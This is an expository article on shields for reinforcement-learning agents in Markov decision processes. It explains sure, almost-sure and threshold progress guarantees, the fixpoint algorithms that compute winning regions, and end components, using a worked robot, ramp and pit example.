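# Almost-sure and sure progress guarantees for shields in Markov decision processes

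## Shields, random environments and three kinds of promise

A shield is a runtime component that restricts or replaces an agent's actions so that a formal specification holds, whatever policy the agent follows. Much of the interest in shields comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent has to explore before it understands the consequences of its actions, and that penalizing dangerous actions during training does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them later. A shield provides this guarantee from outside the agent, relative to a model of the environment.

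Some specifications forbid an event, such as a robot falling into a pit. Others require progress, such as the robot reaching its goal or repeatedly returning to its charging station. Random environments complicate progress requirements. If the goal lies behind a door that sticks on most attempts, no controller can rule out the run on which the door sticks forever, even though that run has probability zero. A designer can therefore promise progress with probability one, but not on every possible run. These two promises are interchangeable for many practical purposes, but they require different computations and rest on different assumptions about the environment.

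### Models, policies and shields

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent picks one of the available actions. The next state is then drawn from a fixed distribution that depends only on the current state and the action, where P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state t. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ …, in which every step has positive probability. For some questions it is enough to keep the transition graph, which records which next states are possible but not their probabilities.

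A policy maps the history to an action or to a distribution over actions. Pushing at the door until it opens is a memoryless policy, since it depends only on the current state. Pushing three times and then giving up requires memory. A policy that tosses a coin before each attempt to decide whether to push is randomized. Once the policy is fixed, only chance affects what happens, so events such as "the robot reaches the goal" have definite probabilities.

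*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history and the agent's proposed distribution over actions, and returns the distribution the agent will use. Because the policy itself is not an input, a shield's guarantee has to hold for every policy, including a half-trained or perverse one.

This definition describes a post-shield, which corrects the agent's action after the agent has chosen it. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of actions to choose from. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call these "post-posed" and "preemptive" shields, respectively. Heck and colleagues' framework converts either kind into the other. The pre-shield offers exactly the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged, and the post-shield replaces any action missing from the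 pre-shield's list with a safe one. In practice, the choice between them depends on the learning algorithm. According to Könighofer and colleagues, a pre-shield is simple to integrate if the algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, as versions of several common algorithms do. A post-shield works with almost anything, including a fully trained policy, but it can slow down exploration, and the reward must be assigned to the action the shield substituted, not the one the agent proposed.

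### The classical safety shield

The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built for learning agents enforces only safety specifications. Its designer supplies two automata, one for the specification and one for a coarse, conservative abstraction of what the environment can do, so the designer doesn't need to know the exact MDP. Together the automata form a game in which an opponent picks any observation that the abstraction permits and the system answers with an action. Solving the game yields the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid every bad state for ever, whatever the opponent does. An action is allowed if all of its possible next states lie in the winning region, and the shield blocks every other action. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield forbids opening the inflow valve above 93 litres, because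 an open valve has to stay open for three seconds and may let in 2 litres per second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct and interferes minimally, meaning that it disables an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, taking that action would leave a positive probability of violating the specification no matter what the agent did afterwards.

This construction does not ensure that the agent makes progress towards a goal. For example, the requirements that Alshiekh and colleagues list for an autonomous car include always driving in the correct lane, never jumping a red light and never exceeding the speed limit, and a car can meet all three by standing still in its lane for ever.

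A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite initial part after which no continuation can repair the violation. Examples are "the robot never enters the pit" and, from Könighofer and colleagues, "the aircraft reaches its target within 30 minutes", which has been violated if the aircraft has not arrived by minute 31. "The aircraft eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, because however long the aircraft has circled, it might still arrive. A safety shield blocks actions that would complete a finite violation or make one inevitable, and it does not stop an agent from dawdling because an agent that only dawdles never takes such an action.

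A shield that only blocks actions can keep the goal within reach but cannot make the agent reach it. For instance, it can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states explicitly that its shield, for a class of temporal-logic specifications called GR(1), keeps liveness achievable from every state the agent visits but does not enforce it. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, also observed that earlier shields for MDPs could not guarantee reaching desirable states. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, give two reasons why most work on shields has stayed with safety. First, a minimally interfering shield needs permissive strategies, which allow a large set of acceptable choices, and liveness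 is poorly suited to them. Second, whether liveness holds is settled only in the infinite limit, while a shield has to act on a finite history.

### Objectives: once, or again and again

Most of what follows concerns two forms of progress, reachability and Büchi objectives. A reachability objective requires the run to visit at least one state in a goal set at least once. A Büchi objective requires the run to visit the goal set infinitely often, which suits a patrol, a delivery round or a robot that has to keep recharging. If Inf(ρ) is the set of states that occur infinitely often on the run ρ, then ρ meets the Büchi objective for a goal set T exactly when Inf(ρ) ∩ T ≠ ∅.

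Reachability is in a sense the simpler of the two. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) notes that it is a special case of Büchi if the goal states are absorbing, meaning that no action leads out of them. A run that enters such a state stays there and so visits it infinitely often. A Büchi objective requires more than reachability only if the agent has to leave the goal and return to it.

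### Sure, almost-sure and threshold guarantees

A process that tosses a fair coin until it shows heads stops with probability one, because the chance that the first n tosses are all tails is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The model still allows an endless sequence of tails, so the process terminates almost surely but not always. *Almost-Sure Termination by Guarded Refinement* (2024) uses it as one of the simplest examples of this behavior.

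A run of probability zero can still happen. As *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) points out, every single infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, including the one that actually comes up. An event of probability one can therefore have exceptions. The endless run of tails is negligible because all the exceptions together still have probability zero.

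The three guarantees make this precise for an agent. Fix a starting state s, a policy π and an objective Φ, understood as the set of runs that meet it. Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017), in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, set out the definitions side by side:

- The guarantee is sure if every run from s that π allows lies in Φ. A policy allows a run if it gives positive probability to each action on it. The probabilities of the environment play no part, and one may as well imagine an opponent who picks each outcome from among the possible ones.
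- It is almost-sure if Pr(Φ) = 1 under π from s. Runs that violate Φ may exist, provided that their total probability is zero.
- It is a threshold guarantee for a number p below one if Pr(Φ) ≥ p.

A sure guarantee implies an almost-sure one, which implies every threshold guarantee, and neither implication can be reversed in general.

Sure and almost-sure guarantees can differ only when the environment is random and the objective demands progress. For safety objectives, they are equivalent. If a policy allows a run that reaches a bad state, the run does so after finitely many steps, and the probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. A policy that avoids bad states with probability one therefore avoids them on every run. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi, 2013) states this as a known fact.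 Because of this equivalence, the designer of a shield that enforces only safety seldom has to say which guarantee is meant. The two are also equivalent when the environment is deterministic. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) states the known result that in games without chance, a player can win surely from exactly the states where the player can win almost surely.

In a finite MDP, a policy that surely reaches a goal does so within a fixed number of steps. To see why, consider the tree of all histories in which the policy has not yet reached the goal. Each history has finitely many continuations and no branch is infinite, so the tree is finite by Kőnig's lemma, and its depth bounds the time to reach the goal. An almost-sure guarantee need not provide such a bound. For example, if reaching the goal requires a fair coin to land heads, the policy will almost surely reach it, but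 any finite number of tosses may all land tails.

Reachability in finite MDPs has no separate case between almost-sure and threshold, where policies come arbitrarily close to probability one but none achieves it. If no policy reaches the target with probability one from some state, the best achievable probability from that state is strictly below one. Doyen and colleagues call the mode in which policies can get as close to probability one as desired "limit-sure", and note that it coincides with the almost-sure mode for reachability in MDPs.

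All these definitions concern a single policy. The winning region for a guarantee is the set of states from which at least one policy gives it, and graph algorithms compute this region for the sure and almost-sure cases. A shield has a harder task, because every policy must meet the objective after the shield's corrections. Keeping the agent inside the winning region is enough for safety but not for progress, and much of the theory of shields for progress deals with what else is needed.

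### A robot, a ramp and a pit

A five-state MDP is enough to show all three guarantees. A robot moves between a corridor C, a ramp R and a lobby L. The other two states are a goal G and a pit D, which the robot cannot leave once it enters.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| C (corridor) | walk | to G |
| | pause | stays in C |
| | turn | to R |
| R (ramp) | push | to G with probability 0.3, otherwise stays in R |
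| | wait | stays in R |
| | jump | to G with probability 0.9, to D with probability 0.1 |
| L (lobby) | cross | to R with probability 0.8, to D with probability 0.2 |
| | idle | stays in L |

The first objective is to reach G. The robot can do so surely from the corridor, since walk has only one outcome and leads to G in one step.

The robot cannot surely reach G from the ramp R, because jump may end in the pit, wait leads nowhere, and push may fail any number of times in a row. But if it always pushes, the probability that the first n attempts all fail is 0.7ⁿ, which is about 0.028 after ten attempts and below 0.001 after twenty. It therefore reaches G with probability one, after 3.3 attempts on average, so the guarantee from R is almost-sure. This is the coin example with a lower chance of success per attempt. The table also shows why an impatient agent might prefer to jump. A single jump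 succeeds with probability 0.9, which repeated pushing exceeds only at the seventh attempt. But a failed jump is permanent, so a policy that ever jumps with positive probability forfeits the almost-sure guarantee.

The only way out of the lobby, L, is cross, which drops the robot into the pit with probability 0.2. Idling first does not change the odds. A robot that crosses and then pushes until it succeeds reaches G with probability 0.8, the highest any policy can achieve. One that crosses and then jumps reaches G with probability 0.72. A designer can therefore offer a threshold guarantee from L only for p up to 0.8.

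These verdicts depend on the exact probabilities to different degrees. If push succeeded with probability 0.001, the robot would need a thousand attempts on average, but the guarantee from R would still be almost-sure. If each push had a one-in-a-million chance of sending the robot into the pit, the guarantee would be lost, because every further attempt would carry the same risk. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) states that the size of a probability is irrelevant to almost-sure objectives, but that any non-zero probability can break them. The figure for L, by contrast, changes whenever the odds of crossing change.

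The Büchi objective requires the robot to visit G infinitely often. An absorbing goal would make repeat visits trivial, so G now returns the robot to R, and the robot must get up the ramp again after every visit. The ramp keeps its almost-sure guarantee because each return trip succeeds with probability one, and so all of them do with probability one. The lobby's guarantee stays at 0.8. The guarantee from the corridor, C, falls from sure to almost-sure, because walk still delivers the first visit surely but every later visit depends on push. No state now offers a sure guarantee, although the probability of success has not fallen from any state.

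If the only bad state is D, the classical safety shield blocks jump on the ramp and cross in the lobby, and allows everything else. The robot can still reach the goal from the corridor and the ramp, but the shield also allows it to pause or wait for ever instead of walking or pushing. In the lobby the only action left is idle, so the goal is unreachable, although an unshielded robot could have reached it from there with probability 4/5. A designer who wants any progress from the lobby has to accept some risk of the robot falling into the pit.

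## Computing where progress can be promised

In a model with five states, one can read the sure and almost-sure guarantees off the table of actions. Larger models need one algorithm per guarantee to find its winning region. Both algorithms work backwards from the goal through the transition graph and share most of their steps. They differ in how they treat an action such as push, which may fail but can be tried again.

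For a state s and an action a, let post(s, a) be the set of states t that can come next, those with P(s, a, t) > 0. On the ramp, post(R, push) = {G, R} and post(R, jump) = {G, D}. The goal G and the pit D each have a single action, stay, which leads back to the same state.

### Growing the sure region from the goal

The computation for the sure guarantee assumes that an opponent picks the worst state in post(s, a). Chatterjee and Henzinger state formally in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games* that, for sure winning, an MDP coincides with a two-player game in which an adversary replaces chance.

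The computation begins with the set Y₀ = T, the goal states. Each pass adds the states that have an action whose outcomes all lie in the set already:

Yₖ₊₁ = Yₖ ∪ {s : some action a has post(s, a) ⊆ Yₖ}.

The computation stops when a pass adds no states. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) proves that the final set contains exactly the states from which the agent can surely reach the goal. The proof covers a wider class of games, in which a second player moves at the same time as the first. An MDP is the case where the second player never has a choice. The algorithm can run in time linear in the size of the model because, when a state joins Y, it only has to process the transitions into that state.

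For the robot, Y₀ = {G}. The first pass adds the corridor C, because walk leads only to G. It does not add the ramp R, because push may leave the robot on R, wait always does, and jump may end in the pit. It does not add the lobby L either, because cross may end in the pit and idle keeps the robot in L. The second pass adds nothing, so the sure region is {C, G}.

The rank of a state is the number of the pass that added it, with rank 0 for the goal states. A state of rank k has at least one action whose outcomes all have rank k − 1 or lower. If the agent always takes such an action, the rank drops at every step and the agent reaches the goal within k steps, without needing memory or randomness. No policy can guarantee a shorter time. Each action in a state of rank k has at least one outcome that was not added before pass k − 1, since otherwise the state would have been added earlier. If such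 an outcome occurs at every step, the agent needs at least k steps to reach the goal. Every pass before the last adds at least one state, so in an MDP with n states no rank exceeds n − 1, and the agent reaches the goal within n − 1 steps.

The final Y is the smallest set that contains the goal and every state with an action leading surely into the set. The largest set in which each state is either a goal or has an action that surely stays in the set would be useless, because it would include all five states. The robot can pause in the corridor, wait on the ramp, idle in the lobby, and stay in the pit, D. Starting from the goal and adding only states with a finite route to it avoids this circular reasoning.

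### The almost-sure region as a shrinking candidate

The almost-sure guarantee allows limited circularity. The ramp is not in the sure region because push can lead back to the ramp, but a robot back on the ramp can push again. A failed jump, however, leaves the robot in the pit. The algorithm has to distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones, but a failure is harmless exactly when it leaves the agent in the winning region, which the algorithm is still computing.

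The way out is to start with an optimistic guess and correct it. Let the candidate set Z contain every state. Within Z, grow a set Y from the goal by adding each state that has an action a satisfying two conditions:

- post(s, a) ⊆ Z, so that no outcome leaves the candidate set;
- post(s, a) ∩ Y ≠ ∅, so that at least one outcome makes progress.

When Y stops growing, it becomes the new Z, and Y starts again from the goal. The algorithm ends when a round leaves Z unchanged. On the robot it takes three rounds.

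| Round | Candidate Z | How Y grows | States dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {C, R, L, G, D} | G, then C and R, then L | D |
| 2 | {C, R, L, G} | G, then C and R | L |
| 3 | {C, R, G} | G, then C and R | none |

In the first round the candidate set Z contains every state, so the first condition always holds and a state only needs some path to the goal, however risky. The corridor qualifies through walk, and the ramp through either push or jump. The lobby joins one step later because cross may lead to the ramp. Only the pit, D, has no path to G. In the second round D is outside Z, which disqualifies jump and cross. The ramp still has push, but the lobby has only idle, which leads back to L and never into Y. Removing L disqualifies no action of the remaining states, so the third round leaves {C, R, G} unchanged as the almost-sure region.

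The lobby (L) shows why a single round is not enough. The agent can reach the goal from there with probability up to 0.8, so the algorithm removes L only after removing the pit has made L's one useful action unacceptable. De Alfaro and colleagues' version of the algorithm reaches the same answer by looking for traps, which are sets of non-goal states that the agent cannot leave with its remaining actions. In each round it removes the largest trap, along with any states from which the agent cannot avoid it, and strikes out every action that might lead to a removed state. Striking out actions can create new traps. The pit is a trap from the start, and the lobby becomes one once the algorithm has struck out the action cross.

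A compact notation makes the two computations easier to compare. Write Pre(Y) for the set of states that have an action with post(s, a) ⊆ Y, and Apre(Z, Y) for the set of states that have an action meeting both conditions above. The symbol μ stands for the smallest set that satisfies an equation, which one reaches by growing from the empty set, and ν for the largest, which one reaches by shrinking from the set of all states. The two regions for reachability are then:

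- sure: μY. T ∪ Pre(Y)
- almost-sure: νZ. μY. T ∪ Apre(Z, Y)

*Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) gives this pair of formulas in a slightly more general form that also keeps the agent out of unsafe states. It replaces chance with an opponent who must play fairly, but the same formulas work with chance. *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) gives the almost-sure formula for games with both chance and an opponent.

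The second formula would give the sure region if Z also started from the empty set and grew. Z would become {G}, then {C, G}, and then stop growing, because R can be added through push only if R is already in Z. The almost-sure region includes the ramp only because R is in the candidate set from the start and no later round removes it.

### The cost of the nested computation

Every round except the last removes at least one state, so an MDP with n states needs at most n rounds. Each round is a search through the graph, so with m transitions the total time is at most proportional to n · m. Computing the sure region takes only a single search.

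The computation needs many rounds when each removal leads to another. Banerjee and colleagues work through a graph of nine states, one of them unsafe. The first round removes the unsafe state, the second removes a state with a transition into it, and the third removes a state with a transition into one of those two, leaving six states. On the same graph, the sure computation removes states in only one pass and keeps only three.

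Büchi objectives need the same kind of nesting. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues, 2011) reduces the time for them from n · m to m · √m, up to a constant factor. An earlier algorithm had matched that bound, but it had to count individual transitions, so it could not be implemented symbolically. A symbolic algorithm stores sets of states as compact diagrams and processes each set in one operation, which makes very large models manageable. The 2011 algorithm needs on the order of n · √m such operations, compared with n² for the classical one.

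They also give a "win-lose" algorithm that identifies states inside and outside the winning region as it runs. The classical algorithm only rules states out, so it cannot confirm that any state is in the region until it finishes. With the win-lose algorithm, a designer who only wants to know whether the agent's starting state offers the guarantee may get an answer early.

### The actions each shield allows

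Each region defines a shield that allows an action if every possible next state lies in the region. The robot's two shields are as follows.

| State | Action | Sure shield, region {C, G} | Almost-sure shield, region {C, R, G} |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | walk | allows | allows |
| | pause | allows | allows |
| | turn | blocks | allows |
| R | push | blocks | allows |
| | wait | blocks | allows |
| | jump | blocks | blocks |
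| L | cross | blocks | blocks |
| | idle | blocks | blocks |

If a shield blocks every action in a state, the robot has no allowed move there, so it has to start inside the region. The sure shield's entries for R then don't matter, because the shield allows the robot to leave the corridor only to enter the goal.

For a robot that starts in the corridor, the shields differ only on the action turn. The sure shield blocks it because no policy can surely reach the goal from the ramp. The almost-sure shield allows it, but a robot that turns gives up the chance to reach the goal surely in one step. It will still reach the goal with probability one, but with no bound on the number of steps. If the robot has another reason to visit the ramp, such as a reward for inspecting it, the sure shield makes that reward unattainable. Both shields block the action jump, even though it succeeds with probability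 0.9.

In the corridor and on the ramp, the almost-sure shield allows exactly the actions that the classical safety shield allows. The two shields treat the lobby, L, differently because the robot can avoid the pit there forever by idling but cannot reach the goal with probability 1. If the corridor had another action leading to L, the safety shield would allow it, but both progress shields would block it. Both progress shields still allow pause, and the almost-sure shield also allows wait, so keeping to allowed actions does not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal.

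### Büchi objectives

For a Büchi objective, reaching a goal state is useful only if the agent can continue from there to the next visit. The formulas therefore count a goal state only if it has an action that surely stays in the candidate set:

- sure: νZ. μY. (T ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y)
- almost-sure: νZ. μY. (T ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Apre(Z, Y)

Even the sure version now has two layers. The inner layer finds the states from which the agent can reach one of the remaining goal states, and the outer layer removes goal states from which the agent cannot continue. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the sure and almost-sure formulas differ only in the operator that determines how Y grows.

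In the variant of the robot example, the only action at G always returns the robot to the ramp, R. The sure computation starts with every state in Z, so G counts as a goal state and Y grows to {C, G} as before. This set becomes the new Z. Since it doesn't contain R, the action at G now leads outside Z, and G no longer counts. There is no other goal state, so Y stays empty and the sure region is empty.

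The almost-sure computation removes the pit in the first round and the lobby in the second, as it did for reachability. The ramp stays in Z throughout, so G still counts, and the region is again {C, R, G}. Its shield allows the same actions in C and R as before.

Under the Büchi objective, one goal state may stop counting while others still count. Banerjee and colleagues' nine-state graph has two goal states, one of which has no way out. The Büchi objective excludes that goal state and a state from which an opponent can force the agent into it, so the region shrinks from six states to four.

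The Büchi computation can also be used for more complicated objectives. A parity objective gives each state a number and requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. Any ω-regular objective, a class that covers the usual temporal-logic specifications, can be written as a parity objective by suitably extending the state space. Chatterjee and colleagues note that computing the almost-sure region for a parity objective with d numbers takes a number of Büchi computations proportional to d.

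For reachability, Büchi and parity objectives, a single deterministic memoryless policy gives the almost-sure guarantee from every state of the region. Such a policy is not always enough when the agent has several goals to keep revisiting. A robot that has to visit both ends of a building infinitely often cannot always turn the same way in the middle, so it has to remember where it is heading or choose at random.

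### Why the transition graph is enough

The formulas use only post(s, a) and no probabilities, so the transition graph determines all four regions. For the sure guarantee, this follows directly from the definition, which concerns only which runs are possible. The almost-sure guarantee is about probability, so it takes a short argument to show that it does not depend on the exact transition probabilities.

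Each state in the final Z of the almost-sure computation for reachability has a rank, given by when it joined Y in the last round. Suppose the agent always takes the action that qualified its current state. Every outcome of that action lies in Z, and at least one has a lower rank. Let p be the smallest probability of any outcome of these actions, and r the highest rank. From any state in Z, the agent reaches the goal within r steps with probability at least pʳ, because at most r outcomes that each lower the rank are enough. If it fails, it is still in Z and can try again. The probability of failing j times in a row is at most (1 − pʳ)ʲ, which tends to zero as j grows. Changing the probabilities changes p and the speed of convergence, but the limit stays at zero as long as p is positive.

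It remains to show that the algorithm never drops a state it should have kept. Suppose that no policy gives the almost-sure guarantee from any state dropped so far, and let s be a state that the next round drops. A policy that reached the goal from s with probability one could use only actions whose outcomes all lie in Z, since from any state outside Z it would fail with positive probability. But s and the other states dropped in this round have no such action with an outcome in Y, or they would have joined Y. The agent would therefore stay forever among these states, none of which is a goal, so no policy gives the guarantee from s either.

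According to de Alfaro and colleagues, it is enough to know for each transition whether its probability is zero, one or something in between. The designer of a shield can therefore work from the graph of possible transitions. Junges and colleagues stress that this graph is the only prior knowledge their almost-sure shield needs, and Anand and colleagues build their shields for liveness from the graph alone. Because exact probabilities aren't needed, the results are robust to modelling errors, which Chatterjee and colleagues give as one reason to compute almost-sure regions. They add that even where a probability below one would be good enough, the simplifications in a model make it hard to choose the right threshold.

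The two computations use the same graph but give different results for the ramp. Apre, unlike Pre, encodes the assumption that a possible outcome will eventually occur if the agent gives it enough chances. If the model lists "opens" as a possible outcome for a door that someone has welded shut, the almost-sure region includes the state in front of it, and no finite number of failed attempts can distinguish that door from one that sticks. The sure region includes that state only if the agent has another route. The almost-sure shield therefore does not need the values of the probabilities, but it depends on the graph being right about which outcomes have positive probability.

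### Why there is a largest winning region

Building a shield on a set of states assumes that there is one right set. If one policy gives the almost-sure guarantee from a state s and another gives it from s′, a third policy can follow the first when it starts in s and the second when it starts in s′. This third policy keeps the guarantee from both states, so all the states that offer the guarantee form one largest winning region. The same argument holds for the sure guarantee.

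Smaller sets can also support a shield. Junges and colleagues call a set of states productive if, from each state in it, some path reaches the goal using only actions whose outcomes all stay in the set. In the robot example, {C, G} is productive because of walk and {R, G} because of push. Their union is the full almost-sure region. A shield for {R, G} would preserve a way to reach the goal almost surely, but it would not help a robot that starts in the corridor. Junges and colleagues look for large regions because a small one may keep a learning agent away from important parts of the system and harm its final performance.

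They also observe that no such largest region exists for quantitative reachability, where the goal must be reached with at least a given probability below one. Suppose the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.75. The states from which some policy achieves this are C, R, L and G, but this list does not determine which actions to allow. A robot that starts on the ramp may jump, because a jump succeeds with probability 0.9. A robot that starts in the lobby may not jump when it reaches the ramp, because crossing and then jumping succeeds with probability only 0.72. Whether a jump from the ramp is acceptable therefore depends on the risk the robot has already taken, which a shield would have to track.

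### Deadlines

In an MDP with n states, each rank in the sure computation is a deadline of at most n − 1 steps. For almost-sure reachability, de Alfaro and colleagues show that the expected time to reach the target is finite, but the actual time is unbounded from every state outside the sure region.

On the ramp, the probability that twenty pushes all fail is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. A designer can therefore set a deadline and accept a small chance of missing it. With 39 pushes, that chance falls below one in a million. If each push succeeded with probability 0.001 instead of 0.3, the same confidence would take 13,809 pushes. The almost-sure region would be identical in both cases, so a designer also needs the probabilities to work out how long the agent may need.

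The expected time can also be very long in a small model. Suppose the robot has to climb twenty ramps in a row, succeeds on each with probability one half, and returns to the bottom of the first ramp whenever it fails. This MDP has 21 states, including the goal at the top, and the robot reaches the top with probability one. It needs over two million attempts at individual ramps on average, the same as the expected number of coin tosses needed to get twenty heads in a row. With a sure guarantee in a model with 21 states, the robot would arrive within twenty steps.

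A Büchi objective requires the robot to return to G infinitely often but sets no deadline for each return. A streak of twenty failed pushes is unlikely if the robot has to reach G only once, but over infinitely many trips, streaks of every finite length occur infinitely often with probability one. A streak of twenty occurs on average about once in 1,250 trips. If G is a charging station and the battery lasts for twenty pushes, the robot will eventually run flat, even though it visits G infinitely often with probability one in the model without the battery. To rule this out, the designer has to include the battery level in the state. An empty battery is then a bad state, like the pit, and the almost-sure region of the extended model is empty because no policy can exclude twenty failures in a row.

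## End components: where an agent can stay forever without progress

The almost-sure shield allows the robot to wait on the ramp and to pause in the corridor, and a robot that does either forever never reaches the goal. A failed push also leaves the robot where it was, but a run of failed pushes ends with probability one. The waiting and pausing loops are end components, parts of the MDP where an agent can stay forever, but the failed-push loop is not. Apart from runs whose total probability is zero, an agent that takes only allowed actions can miss its goal only by staying in an end component forever.

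### Closed and connected

An end component consists of a non-empty set of states E and, for each state in E, a non-empty set of actions. It satisfies two conditions:

- It is closed. If a is one of the chosen actions in s, then post(s, a) ⊆ E, so no outcome leaves E.
- It is strongly connected. From each state in E, the chosen actions offer a path to every other state in E.

An end component is defined by its actions as well as its states, so the same state can belong to several end components. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) therefore treats an end component as a set of state-action pairs.

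When the goal is absorbing, the robot example has five end components, each with one state and one action: pause at C, wait at R, idle at L, stay at G and stay at D. The action push belongs to none of them. It may lead to G, so a closed set that contains push must also contain G, but the robot cannot return from G to the ramp.

The Büchi variant adds an action, "return", that takes the robot from G back to the ramp. There are now six end components.

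| End component | Maximal? | Contains G? | Almost-sure shield allows all its actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pause at C | yes | no | yes |
| wait at R | no | no | yes |
| push at R, return at G | no | yes | yes |
| push and wait at R, return at G | yes | yes | yes |
| idle at L | yes | no | no |
| stay at D | yes | no | no |

If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, because the agent can cross from one to the other through the shared state and none of their actions leads out of the union. For example, the fourth row of the table is the union of the second and third. Each state therefore lies in at most one maximal end component (MEC), so an MDP with n states has at most n MECs. The total number of end components can be far larger. If the agent had ten ways of standing still on the ramp, every non-empty set of them would form an end component, giving 1,023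 end components in the same MEC.

*Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2021) assumes that no state has a transition to itself and calls an end component trivial if it has only one state. This convention is convenient for graph algorithms, but a shield designer cannot adopt it, because staying in one state is the simplest way for an agent to make no progress.

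### Where runs settle

Luca de Alfaro's 1997 doctoral thesis contains the central theorem about end components. Under any policy, even one that is randomized and uses unlimited memory, the state-action pairs that occur infinitely often on a run form an end component with probability one.

The proof must establish both conditions of the definition. For closure, suppose the agent takes action a in state s infinitely often, and let t be a state that follows each time with probability p > 0, whatever happened before. From any given point in the run, the probability that the agent takes a in s at least k more times and that t follows none of the first k is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. So the probability that the agent takes a in s infinitely often after that point and t never follows is zero. A run has countably many points, so the probability that this happens from at least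 one of them is also zero. Therefore t occurs infinitely often with probability one. Because t has finitely many actions, the agent takes at least one of them infinitely often, so t appears in the limit set together with an action.

The proof that the limit set is connected doesn't use probability. From some point on, the run contains only pairs that occur infinitely often. If s and t are both in the limit set, the run visits s after that point and later visits t. The part of the run between these visits is a path from s to t that uses only pairs in the set.

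On the run where every push fails, the only pair that occurs infinitely often is push at R. The set containing only this pair is not closed, since push can also lead to G, so by the theorem, such runs have probability zero. The set containing only wait at R is closed, so a robot can stay in it with probability one.

Different runs of the same policy may settle in different end components. In the Büchi variant, a robot could toss a fair coin when it first reaches the ramp, then wait forever after heads and always push after tails. Half of its runs would settle in the second row of the table and the other half in the third.

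Only the closure step depends on the environment. It assumes that every possible outcome of an action has a fixed positive probability on each attempt. If an obstacle made push less and less likely to succeed, the robot could push infinitely often and succeed only finitely often, or never.

### The gap between allowed and winning policies

A policy that gives the almost-sure guarantee takes only allowed actions until it reaches the goal, because every policy has a positive probability of failure outside the winning region. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) gives the general principle that an agent that wins almost surely must remain forever in states from which it can win almost surely. For a Büchi objective, the restriction therefore applies at every step, even after the first visit to the goal. A shield that blocks only the actions that are not allowed never interferes with a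 winning policy.

The converse is false because an allowed policy can wait or pause forever and never reach the goal. By the limit theorem, every run that misses the goal, except for a set of runs with probability zero, settles in an end component that has no goal state and uses only allowed actions. If the allowed actions contain no such component, every allowed policy reaches the goal with probability one, so the shield already guarantees progress. If they contain one, an agent that enters it can stay there forever, and a shield that only checks whether each action is allowed will never intervene.

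The robot example with an absorbing goal has two such components, pause at C and wait at R. If the shield also blocked these two actions, the robot could only walk or turn in the corridor and push on the ramp, and every policy over these three actions reaches G with probability one.

Sometimes an agent can loop forever without taking any action that is useless on its own. Suppose the ramp had another action, back, that leads to the corridor. The shield would allow it, since the corridor is in the winning region. The robot could then turn to the ramp, go back to the corridor, and repeat this forever without ever pausing or waiting. Turn and back form an end component together, although neither does so alone. A winning policy might use either of them, for instance to inspect the ramp once before walking to the goal. To break the loop by blocking actions, the designer has to block turn or back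 permanently, even for agents that would have used it only a few times.

Checking for end components is not enough for the sure guarantee, because an opponent who picks the outcomes can keep a run inside a loop that is not closed, such as a series of failed pushes. Every policy limited to a given set of actions surely reaches the goal only if those actions allow no cycle that avoids the goal among the states the agent can reach. The almost-sure guarantee can hold despite such a cycle, as long as the run may eventually leave it by chance.

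For a Büchi objective, a goal state in a MEC shows that some policy succeeds there, but not that every policy that stays there does. In the Büchi variant, the MEC in the fourth row of the table contains G, and a robot inside it can return to G infinitely often with probability one. But that MEC also contains the component in the second row, wait at R, which does not include G, so the robot can stay in the MEC forever without returning to G.

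### Finding the maximal end components

The classical algorithm for MEC decomposition follows the definition closely. It starts with the transition graph of the whole MDP and repeats three steps:

1. Find the strongly connected components of the graph, which are the largest sets of states in which every state has a path to every other.
2. For each component, look for actions with a possible outcome outside it. If there are none, and at least one action remains, the component is a MEC.
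3. Otherwise delete those actions, along with any state that has no actions left, and return to the first step with what remains of the component.

A deletion never removes part of an end component. If an action may lead out of a strongly connected component, it may take the agent to a state with no path back, so no end component can contain the action.

In the Büchi variant, the strongly connected components are {C}, {R, G}, {L} and {D}. The algorithm deletes walk and turn at C because they lead to other components, and jump at R and cross at L because they may. This leaves pause, push, wait, return, idle and stay. A second pass deletes nothing more, so the result is the four MECs in the table.

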